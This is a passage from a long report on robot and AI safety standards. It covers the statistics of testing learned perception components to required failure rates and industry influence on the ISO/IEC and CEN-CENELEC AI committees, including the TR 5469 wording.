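The IEEE has approved at least two related projects since the report came out, although neither is specifically about humanoids. One, approved in November 2025, covers how researchers should design and document studies of people interacting with robots. The other, approved in June 2026, is a recommended practice on safety and trust in human-robot relationships, and it excludes industrial automation and manufacturing robots. ISO has gone furthest on stability, with its draft standard for robots that need active control to stay upright.

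### Does anyone have to follow these documents?

Uptake so far seems mostly academic. For example, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes IEEE 2846 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in the framework for assuring automated cars. The IEEE 2846 working group has sought a wider audience through liaison agreements with ISO and with SAE, the vehicle engineers' association (IEEE, 2021), and later by presenting its work at meetings with government and industry. There is little sign that regulators or certifiers require any of the four documents.

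An IEEE standard has the backing of whoever joined the ballot group, rather than of national bodies as at ISO. A regulator that relies on an IEEE standard therefore cannot assume that its own country's unions, insurers or safety authorities had a say. Critics of the IEEE's model can argue that this is a drawback of open participation.

Defenders of IEEE standards can reply that regulators are as free to refer to an IEEE standard as to an ISO one. ISO and IEC can also adopt an IEEE standard, as they did in 2022 with IEEE 7000, which covers ethical concerns in system design. Anyone can join the IEEE 7009 working group and read the standard for free, which helps a small robot maker that needs to check a clause.

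Wi-Fi, the IEEE's best-known success, supports this reply less than it seems to. Makers follow the Wi-Fi standard because a device that doesn't meet it won't connect. A robot with a poor fail-safe mechanism works normally until the mechanism is needed, so safety standards depend much more on regulators, customers and insurers to demand them.

The IEEE isn't reliably faster than ISO either. It approved the IEEE 7009 project on 15 June 2017, one day after ISO began work on the new ISO 10218-1, and published its standard only seven months before ISO did. It had originally planned to finish in 2019. IEEE 2846 was much quicker, with an initial draft in 2020 and publication in 2022, but it covers a far narrower subject and leaves others to choose the values, which is the hardest decision.

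IEEE 2846 probably has the best chance of wider use because it doesn't need a regulator's endorsement. ISO 21448 already calls for developers to justify the remaining risk, and a carmaker can use IEEE 2846's assumptions in that justification. If the carmaker assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, the assessor can ask for the data behind that figure and reject the justification if the data come from only three hours of light traffic on a campus.

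## How much testing can show that a learned component is safe enough?

To check a claimed error rate, an assessor has to know how much test data would support it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 ties the size of a test to the target failure rate and the confidence level that developers want, but doesn't include a worked example. A short calculation shows that developers can realistically prove a limit on how often a detector misses a person, but usually can't prove that it meets the limits on dangerous failures per hour in the functional safety standards.

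### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a person detector has probability *p* of missing each worker who approaches, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it misses no one in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The developer wants to show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. A test of 100 encounters would prove very little, because a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass it 90% of the time. The test has to be long enough that such a detector would probably fail. At 95% confidence, it may pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

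(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For *p* = 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 encounters, and the approximation gives 3,000. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For a function that runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*), and the same reasoning gives *T* ≥ 3/λ. To show that a safety function has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours, engineers need three million failure-free hours, or 342 years.

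SIL 2 and PL d allow at most one failure in a million hours. The 2022 draft of ISO 10218 required this level for a protective stop. The table applies the rule to the failure rates in Lundteigen (2026), *Machine Safety*, a university text. It also includes SIL 4, which the machinery standards don't use.

| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free running needed (95% confidence) |
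|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| c | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |
| – | 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years |

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same multiples for each SIL but points out that IEC 61508 sets no such figures for software on its own. The standard does encourage statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition highly recommends it for safety validation at SIL 4, where it would take longest, although another part of the standard notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

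### Allowing some misses

The zero-failure test is easy to explain, but it rejects many good detectors. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, criticised the "three times rule" for this reason and advised planners to choose the test length and the number of allowed failures together.

If the developer allows *k* misses, the test must be long enough that a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would have *k* or fewer misses only 5% of the time. When misses are rare, the Poisson distribution gives the required length. This table is for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

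| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

A detector twice as good as required would therefore fail the zero-failure test more than three times out of four. To be likely to pass, developers need a detector much better than the limit, or a much longer test that allows some failures. The same multipliers apply to hours, so allowing one dangerous failure raises the required test time from 342 years to 541.

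### Testing encounters instead of hours

The person detector can fail dangerously only when somebody approaches, so the developer doesn't have to test it during the hours in between. As in the earlier demand-rate calculation, the rate of dangerous misses is the number of encounters per hour times the chance of a miss in each encounter.

If a worker steps into the arm's path once every 100 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in 10,000 encounters. Showing that the component meets this limit takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 500 hours of testing if the team stages one encounter a minute. If workers step in every hour, the limit allows only one miss in a million, and the same team needs 50,000 hours, or almost six years without a break.

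Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, shows how the amount of testing aircraft software needs depends on how often it receives inputs. To show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, with each test taking a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need about 1.1 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month would need only 16 days. Butler and Finelli did not think this helped much, because flight controls get many inputs a second and nobody can slow them down. A protective stop in a quiet factory is a more favourable case because it is needed less often.

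### Three assumptions that learned components strain

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they match real use, and that the component doesn't change. These assumptions already cause problems for ordinary software, and each is harder to satisfy for learned components.

Test trials are most obviously not independent when developers count each picture as a trial. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 3,000 pictures of one worker in five minutes. If the network recognises that worker easily, it may get every picture right, but the developer has learned only about that worker. Thirty pictures each of 100 workers are closer to 100 trials than to 3,000, and 100 trials without a miss only support a claim that the miss rate is below 3 in 100.

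Ladkin requires that a program's response not depend on what happened before. Many image networks meet this requirement because they process each picture separately. However, pictures taken in a factory are related to one another, because the same people, clothes and lighting recur.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a classifier that monitors an automated car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. Their assessor wants to claim that the classifier is wrong less than once in 100 decisions, but is not quite certain that the decisions are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, the confidence that the assessor can guarantee in this claim rises at first, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a poor classifier that has stayed in easy conditions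 would probably also produce a very long perfect run. More hours of testing in the same quiet factory, for example, can therefore lower the guaranteed confidence.

The second assumption is that the test matches real use, and Ladkin insists that the distributions of inputs in the two be identical, not merely similar. One of his examples is software with a hidden maintenance mode. If a rare combination of inputs switches that mode on in the new application, the software fails, even though every other input matches the old record. For the person detector, suppose that nobody in the 3,000 test encounters wore a rain cape, that one worker in 100 at the factory wears one, and that the detector misses half of those workers. The detector passes the test perfectly but misses at least one worker in 200 at the factory, which is five times the limit.

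Hours in service are even weaker evidence, because they count as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A worker whom the detector misses may step back before the arm arrives, and nobody records the miss. False alarms are also hard to count. As Salako and Muhammad note, a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it, and the estimate depends on their model.

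Retraining breaks the third assumption because it can change any of the weights, so the 3,000 encounters become evidence about a detector no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about repairs to conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A bad repair can do unlimited harm, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

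A manufacturer that retrains its detector every six months can collect at most 4,380 hours of evidence on each version from each machine. It would need almost 700 machines to collect three million hours in that time, and by then it would be replacing the version it had collected the evidence on.

Retraining after each failed test and trying again also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Suppose that ten successive versions are all exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same test encounters is worse, because the developer can tune the detector to them.

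Salako and Muhammad describe recent methods for applying some of the evidence from an old version to a new one. One method requires arguing that the new version is an improvement. That argument is plausible for a small correction to ordinary code, but harder to defend for a retrained network, which usually makes a few new mistakes.

### The two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used an aircraft requirement that implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even 10,000 systems tested side by side in real time would need about 114 years to show a single failure.

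They also considered whether developers could repair each fault found in testing and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Using data from one experimental program, they estimated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

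Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief and updates it as results come in. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance that software survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half. So 1,000 hours of testing without a failure give even odds of another 1,000 without one, but provide little evidence about the next million. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the component will run that long without failing.

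Both papers were about conventional software, whose developers can at least argue that a small, simple program may contain no faults at all. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think this argument is unavailable for machine learning because failures are too easy to find. But the failure-rate limit for a factory machine at SIL 2 is 1,000 times looser than the 10⁻⁹ per hour that Littlewood and Strigini quote for airliners. Tests can therefore come closer to demonstrating the required failure rate in a factory, and engineers have several ways to narrow the remaining gap.

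### Asking less of the learned component

One option is to restrict where the detector operates. The factory could fix the lighting, require high-visibility jackets and keep reflective film out of the cell. Testing would still need 3,000 encounters, but they would be much easier to choose because fewer kinds would be possible. Someone would also have to enforce the restrictions, perhaps with a light sensor that stops the arm when a lamp fails. Developers can also estimate a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one global rate, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for perception in automated driving. That prevents good results in daylight from hiding bad ones at dusk. It takes more testing, because 20 situations that must each meet the limit need 60,000 encounters.

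A supervision function or a conventional back-up reduces the hours of testing needed. If a separate device misses only one in 100 of the learned component's dangerous failures, the component can have 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour and the whole function will still meet a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 hours of testing, or about four months with ten machines.

This calculation depends on the two failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others and one program's failure suggests that the input is hard for the other too. A laser scanner and a camera network have less in common than two camera networks, but a worker lying flat behind a pallet may be hard for both to detect.

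### Simulation

Simulation seems to remove the time limit on testing. A thousand simulated cells running at ten times normal speed complete three million hours of operation in 300 hours, and the simulator tracks the position of every simulated worker, so it records every miss.

The result applies only to the simulated factory. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves something that the simulator doesn't reproduce, such as an unusual reflection, and the detector misses all of those people, its true miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, and no number of simulated trials will reveal this. Developers have to validate the simulator against real tests, so the number of real encounters still limits how low a failure rate they can justify. Simulation is more convincing as a way to find weaknesses than as evidence of a low failure rate.

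### Using prior evidence

Developers usually have some evidence about a component before they test it, such as results from an earlier detector or from the same design in another factory. Using this evidence can shorten the test considerably. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's testing office, compares two plans that each allow one failure. The conventional plan requires 7,780 miles of driving, while the Bayesian plan, which takes earlier evidence into account, requires 2,940.

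The difficulty is justifying the prior belief. Salako and Muhammad use a cautious method in which the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation then assumes the least favourable case consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree *a* that the detector misses no more than a fraction ε of people, and wants to claim a limit of *b*. After *n* encounters without a miss, the guaranteed confidence in that claim is

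*a*(1 − ε)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Let *b* be 1 in 1,000 and ε be 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after 830 encounters, far fewer than 3,000. One who starts 50% confident needs 3,270. Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%, which the developer has to support with other evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, cautions that expensive analyses that put the chance of an accident low enough for authorisation are often wrong.

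A single failure can also sharply reduce confidence in a component. Salako and Muhammad distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. If the assessor's beliefs leave open the possibility that a good classifier never misses a danger, one miss rules out that possibility, guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. If the assessor has evidence that both kinds of error have some minimum rate, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, a failure after about 900 billion correct decisions means that about ten trillion more are needed for confidence to recover. An assessor who counted failures without separating the two types would estimate that recovery needed about a thousandth as many. A clause on testing should therefore require developers to record the type of each error.

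Prior evidence may be most useful when a component is introduced gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a few vehicles and uses their safe operation to justify a limited period with more. This is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic, in which a failure-free record supports predictions about a similar amount of future use. The first workers or road users exposed to the component still face more uncertainty about its safety than later ones.

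### Proofs for small networks

Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, engineers might train a small network to predict how far an arm travels after braking, given its speed and load. They could then try to prove that, for every permitted speed and load, the network never predicts a shorter distance than a conservative physical formula gives. This is realistic because the network has only two inputs and the requirement is clear.

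For image networks, proofs usually concern local robustness, meaning that changes to a given picture within stated bounds do not alter the network's answer. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that the available proof methods could handle only a limited number of neurons or changing inputs, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. They proposed statistical guarantees instead.

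Better proof tools would handle larger components, but they would not supply the missing specification. A proof that the detector still finds a worker when the picture gets 5% darker does not show that it will find a different worker. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real factory may differ from that description.

### What could a numerical clause require?

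SC 42 and ISO/IEC's software engineering committee have written a Technical Specification on testing AI systems, TS 42119-2. National bodies voted on the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), between June and August 2025. It applies the general software-testing standards to AI, includes test types for data quality and models, and contains both requirements and guidance. Developers choose their tests according to the risks they identify. Its scope and headings mention coverage measures but not sample sizes or confidence levels. Bensalem and colleagues warn that coverage measures borrowed from conventional software may be unrelated to the property that matters, so coverage is a poor substitute for an error rate. A safety committee could use TS 42119-2 for the test process and records, but would have to write the numerical requirement itself.

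For the person detector, that requirement might be: "For each specified operating condition, the developer shall demonstrate with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 persons." To make it hard to evade, the committee would also have to require that

- one person's approach counts as one trial, however many pictures the camera takes
- the developer fixes the number of trials and allowed misses before testing
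- the test encounters represent the intended workplace, and nobody has used them to train or select the detector
- every change to the weights leads to a new test with fresh encounters, unless the developer can justify keeping some of the old evidence
- the machine stops, or relies on another safeguard, outside the tested conditions.

An assessor could check all of this, although whether the encounters are representative would remain partly a matter of judgement. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is also feasible if the developer can find enough different people and situations for 30,000 encounters.

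For most workplaces, it would be dishonest to require the developer to prove by testing that the detector alone has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Such a clause would also conflict with the verifiability rule in the ISO/IEC *Directives*. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, expected standards to leave out numerical objectives for software altogether, because developers can't meet them in every case. But he warned that developers who only follow such a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

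A committee can avoid both problems by setting a per-encounter limit for the detector and an hourly limit for the complete safety function. With a detector that barely meets its own limit, the function can still exceed the hourly limit tenfold, as in the earlier SIL 2 example. The manufacturer would then have to make people enter the arm's path less often, prove a lower miss rate, or add a conventional device that catches more than nine in ten of the people the detector misses.

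## Whose interests shape the wording?

Technology companies supply many of the people who write AI standards, and their influence shows in a few places in TR 5469. The clearest example is a sentence that calls an Nvidia product "certified" without naming a certifier. Showing that any company weakened a safety requirement is much harder, because the committees keep most drafts and comments private.

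### Who holds the posts?

A few people have far more say over a text than others. The project editor keeps the draft and makes the agreed changes. The convenor of a working group runs its meetings and judges when the experts agree. A national body provides the secretariat, which handles documents and ballots. ANSI, the US member of ISO, provides the secretariat for SC 42.

According to slides from the subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, Takashi Egawa and Riccardo Mariani were the editors of TR 5469 and presented its draft in 2022. SC 42's papers identify people by country, so they list Egawa under Japan and Mariani under Italy, with no employer for either. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) also names Mariani as one of 12 convenors.

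Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, names some committee leaders' employers. SC 42's chair is a vice-president in Huawei's research arm. The convenors include employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who spent 17 years at Microsoft. Nelson Shea, who leads the working group for ISO 10218, is publicly known to work for Universal Robots.

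India is one of the few countries that publish details of their experts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* shows nine Indians in the group on testing AI, five of them from companies (two from TCS and one each from Intel, Samsung and Lytx). An earlier version of the list shows only one Indian expert in JWG 4, which is drafting TS 22440. That expert was from an educational foundation and had stopped responding. A note adds that experts "need to be identified for active contribution". By August 2024 three more people had asked to join.

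The lists also show that not everyone who registers takes part. Eight of the 19 Indian registrants listed under the working group that produced TR 5469 had not answered the bureau's latest enquiry.

SC 42 records objections to its resolutions by country. At the October 2024 meeting it passed 34 resolutions, nine of them over at least one objection. The United Kingdom objected to six and the United States to four. The most contested one launched a ballot on a standard for the quality of data that generative AI produces. Australia, Germany, the UK and the US objected, and four other countries abstained. The proposed editor came from India, and that country's list gives his employer as ABB, which makes industrial equipment.

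None of these entries includes a reason, and most concern whether to start or extend a project, not how to word it. But they show that countries are willing to object openly, which makes the lack of objections in April 2024 more significant. Nobody objected then when SC 42 split TS 22440 into requirements, guidance and examples, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). If any country opposed binding requirements for AI in safety functions, it did not say so then.

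SC 42 set up formal liaisons with the ISO and IEC machinery safety committees only in October 2024, nine months after TR 5469 came out. Individual machinery safety specialists could have joined earlier through their national bodies, and SC 42 did work with the IEC 61508 software team.

### Counting Europe's AI committee

The best figures on membership come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. JTC 21 does not write TS 22440, but it draws on SC 42's work, and more than a third of its projects closely resemble ISO/IEC standards.

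CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others from posts and conference profiles, finding 143 people in total.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

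The 55% figure combines companies and consultancies. The group included consultancies because they don't have to disclose which clients they represent. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four people each.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that it could not confirm every membership, but sees no reason to assume that the self-reporting is biased. This view seems too generous, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that civil servants lack. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts above 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people. The share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if none of the 57 belonged to either group, and 68% if all of them did.

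In the same response, the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. But a year later, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 began in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

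The two counts may not conflict. If "independents" includes self-employed consultants, not counting them as industry could reverse the majority. Companies alone make up only 38% of the LinkedIn sample. The Commission did not give the response rate or define the categories, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

Head counts also don't show how the work gets done. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts defending comments made by another country's expert who worked for the same company. In a committee that looks for sustained opposition, one company's view can easily be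 mistaken for broad agreement when experts from several countries express it.

National committees show a similar pattern. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the UK committee's 89 members came from civil society. There is little evidence about the international committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large technology companies dominate them almost completely, but the latest ISO figures it could find were from 2004.

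### What it costs to take part

EU law gives four kinds of interest a right to be represented in European standards work, and one organisation represents each. These organisations have no vote. They receive EU grants that cover all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
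| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

An organisation with few people can still hold an important post, as Small Business Standards does. But the unions, whose members work next to the robots, receive the smallest grant. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the European trade union confederation, described gathering feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. A large company can absorb that workload, along with the membership fees that national bodies charge, the travel costs that experts usually pay themselves, and delays like the nine months one non-profit waited for access to documents.

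The four organisations have no automatic place in ISO or IEC, where TS 22440 and ISO 10218 come from. At its two meetings in 2024, SC 42 set up liaisons with outside bodies including MedTech Europe (a trade association), the World Economic Forum and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. None of the new liaisons was with a union, consumer group or insurer.

Workplace accident insurers have no category of their own in the EU scheme, although they pay when a machine injures somebody. In Germany, they are represented alongside employers, unions and government in KAN, the commission that criticised IEC 61508 for lacking usable information on AI.

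ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out that people outside the committees can comment during the public enquiry, even if they do not belong to their national body. But by then the committee has settled most of the technical content. A safety representative who knows that workers kneel behind a pallet to clear jams could improve a list of test scenarios at the first draft. At the enquiry, the same comment would be one of hundreds of proposed changes to a finished text.

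### How the wording of TR 5469 changed

Parts of two drafts are public, so readers can look for traces of influence in the text. The 2022 slides by Egawa and Mariani summarise that November's draft. A preview of the September 2023 draft shows the editors' corrections two weeks before the final vote opened.

The scope lists the same three items in both drafts and in the published report. The September 2023 draft also has the same clauses as the published report, in the same order. Nearly all the visible corrections are minor, such as changing "lifecycle" to "life cycle" and replacing an old definition of "system" with a newer one. A dispute is more likely over the classification table, because it determines which components count as having no adequate method. SC 42 already had a classification scheme in November 2022, but the preview stops at the definitions, so it does not show whether anybody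 changed the table late in the process.

On their slides, Egawa and Mariani wrote that a back-up "can be designed" with conventional techniques, which presents this to engineers as an option. The published report mostly describes methods in the plain present tense, as in "FMEA is applied at the process level" (FMEA is a way of listing how things can fail). That wording makes a method sound like something every competent engineer already does.

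Two grammatical errors in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards suggest how this came about: continued training "overemphasizes common data and overlook extreme, but critical, conditions", and AI technology "automatically generates rules, or apply judgement". "Overlook" and "apply" would be correct after "can" or "may", so somebody probably deleted one of those words and forgot to change the second verb. The first error is already in the September 2023 draft, where an editor corrected the spelling of "overemphasises" but didn't correct "overlook".

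The drafting rules for Technical Reports explain why the editors removed "should", and "may" where it gave permission. The rules do not forbid "can", and the published report still uses it in places. The editors seem to have applied the rules more strictly than necessary, which made some sentences wrong. For example, "Each element belongs to a different AI technology class" is false because two elements can be in the same class. No vendor gains from that error, so clumsy editing is a better explanation than lobbying.

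### The product that "is certified"

Nvidia makes chips for AI and much of the software that runs on them. Its program TensorRT converts a trained model into a form that runs efficiently in the finished product. In Annex A of TR 5469, SC 42 reviews the techniques in IEC 61508, including the use of certified tools. It explains that using certified tools is difficult for AI because developers typically use off-the-shelf software. It then contrasts TensorFlow, which developers use for training, with TensorRT, which prepares the model for use and which it says "is certified".

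SC 42 does not say which version of TensorRT is certified, to which standard or SIL, or by whom. These details matter to developers because a certificate normally covers a particular version under stated conditions. A manufacturer that upgrades TensorRT to fix a bug might unknowingly lose the benefit of the certificate.

At least five tables in the annex also use Nvidia's CUDA C++ libraries as the example of software that programmers can review in the usual way. A table of example technologies in the main text has seven Nvidia items, including TensorRT and CUDA C++. That table is less one-sided because it also lists products from Intel, Google and others and states that the examples are not exhaustive.

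According to a footnote to the table of examples, SC 42 names products for the convenience of users, and this "does not constitute an endorsement by ISO or IEC". The foreword of the September 2023 draft has a similar disclaimer for every trade name in the document. Such a disclaimer is adequate for a list of examples but not for the sentence on TensorRT, which makes a factual claim that readers need to be able to check.

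The sentence may have an innocent origin. An expert who used TensorRT at work could have suggested it as the one certified tool they knew, and perhaps nobody else in the group knew enough to question the example. Any expert in the group could have proposed the sentence, so neither the editors' role nor an Nvidia employee's presence among SC 42's convenors shows who did. SC 42 could have made the same point without a trade name by explaining that a tool for converting trained models is conventional software and can be certified separately from the model.

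The practical harm is probably small, because TR 5469 sets no requirements and a careful assessor will ask to see the certificate. The sentence could still help Nvidia make a sale, especially if certification bodies treat the report as binding in practice, as Myklebust and colleagues expect.

### Three explanations for the same text

Critics who suspect capture by vendors can point to more than TensorRT. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying had often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations. The AI technology classes also suit chip makers, because their libraries fall into Class I and the difficult classes mostly concern trained models, which are their customers' responsibility.

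However, that division makes good technical sense because libraries are much easier to review. TR 5469 also departs from the wording that companies might prefer in how it defines risk. SC 42's other standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Commission rejected one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the AI Act's quality management rules partly because of this definition, and the expert who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory said it would let companies weigh people's rights against profit. TR 5469 quotes the definition but uses the one from IEC 61508, which is based on the probability and severity of harm.

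A second suspicion is that experts from the established safety industry might keep learned components out of safety functions for longer than the evidence justifies. TR 5469 and ISO 10218 both rely heavily on conventional devices to constrain learned components, which benefits makers of scanners and light curtains. More assessment also means more work for certifiers, and Corporate Europe Observatory found two people on JTC 21 from DEKRA, a testing and certification company.

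But Morikawa and Matsubara also proposed a separate monitor, so the idea is not unique to the committees. A committee that wanted to protect scanner makers probably would not have created usage level A1, which covers AI that replaces the scanner.

The remaining explanation is that committees need people who know the technology, and most of those people work for companies. The Commission takes this view, and rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups because those rules would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. The need for expertise is a good reason to have companies on the committees, but it does not explain why so few members come from elsewhere, since knowledge of how accidents happen is just as relevant as knowledge of neural networks.

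Someone who has spent twenty years designing light curtains may sincerely believe that they are safer, and may be right.

The committees' records could help separate these explanations. National bodies submit comments with a proposed change and a reason, and the committee responds to each one. Suppose vendors send 300 comments on a draft, unions and insurers send 30, and the committee accepts 60% from each side. Vendors have made 180 changes and the others 18, which points to unequal resources rather than favouritism. If the committee accepted 60% from vendors and only 20% from the others, for comments with equally good technical reasons, favouritism would be more likely. A researcher would learn most from cases where a "shall" became a "should", by checking who asked for the change, who employed them, what reason they gave and who objected.

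Once TS 22440 is published, readers can compare the requirements in Part 1 with the guidance in Part 2. This test doesn't need the comments, but it is weaker. If Part 1 requires many documents but leaves every limit on errors to Part 2, vendors and certifiers would both benefit. The committee could still reply that nobody knew how to set the limits.

### Who can read the drafts and the standards?

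CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else attended and who employs them. The internal platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so a researcher with full access would still have to find out separately who each expert works for.

The Commission defends this secrecy mainly by arguing that disclosure would harm the business of CEN and CENELEC, which hold rights in the drafts and sell the finished standards. Another possible reason is that experts may speak more frankly about weaknesses in their employers' products when nobody will quote them. That would justify hiding who said what in a meeting, but it is a poor reason to hide who employs the members, which the UK and French standards bodies already disclose for their national AI committees.

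Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 and closed it on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). Because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so its outcome does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want the Commission to write some specifications itself, through a more open process.

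Anyone can read a finished standard, but usually only by buying it. A PDF of TR 5469 costs €240.79 from one reseller, although the Bureau of Indian Standards has the identical text on its website. Part 2 of ISO 10218 cites about 40 other standards. At the same price each, buying them all would cost an integrator more than €9,600, which is trivial for a carmaker but not for a three-person robotics firm or a union branch. Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work, and that without this income they would need more money from governments or from the companies that already dominate the committees.

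On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice weakened the case for putting standards behind paywalls. The European Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of several harmonised standards, which are European standards that manufacturers can use to show compliance with EU law. The court ruled that these standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them.

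The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that reading, it does not cover TR 5469, which is not a harmonised standard, and would not cover TS 22440 either. If a European standard based on TS 22440 is eventually listed, the public should be able to get it from the Commission, but it is less clear whether they could also get the documents it refers to. If the listed standard required developers to follow IEC 61508, a reader might get that short standard free and still have to buy the seven parts of IEC 61508, which contain most of the requirements.

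## Can consensus committees keep pace with AI?

Committees keep pace with AI fairly well when they state what a machine must achieve, such as how soon a robot arm must stop, but they fall behind when they describe how to build and check learned components. The EU has already postponed part of its AI Act, partly to wait for standards. Quicker voting would help only a little, since most of the time goes into writing drafts and settling comments.

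### How long the documents took

| Document | Work began | Main votes | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
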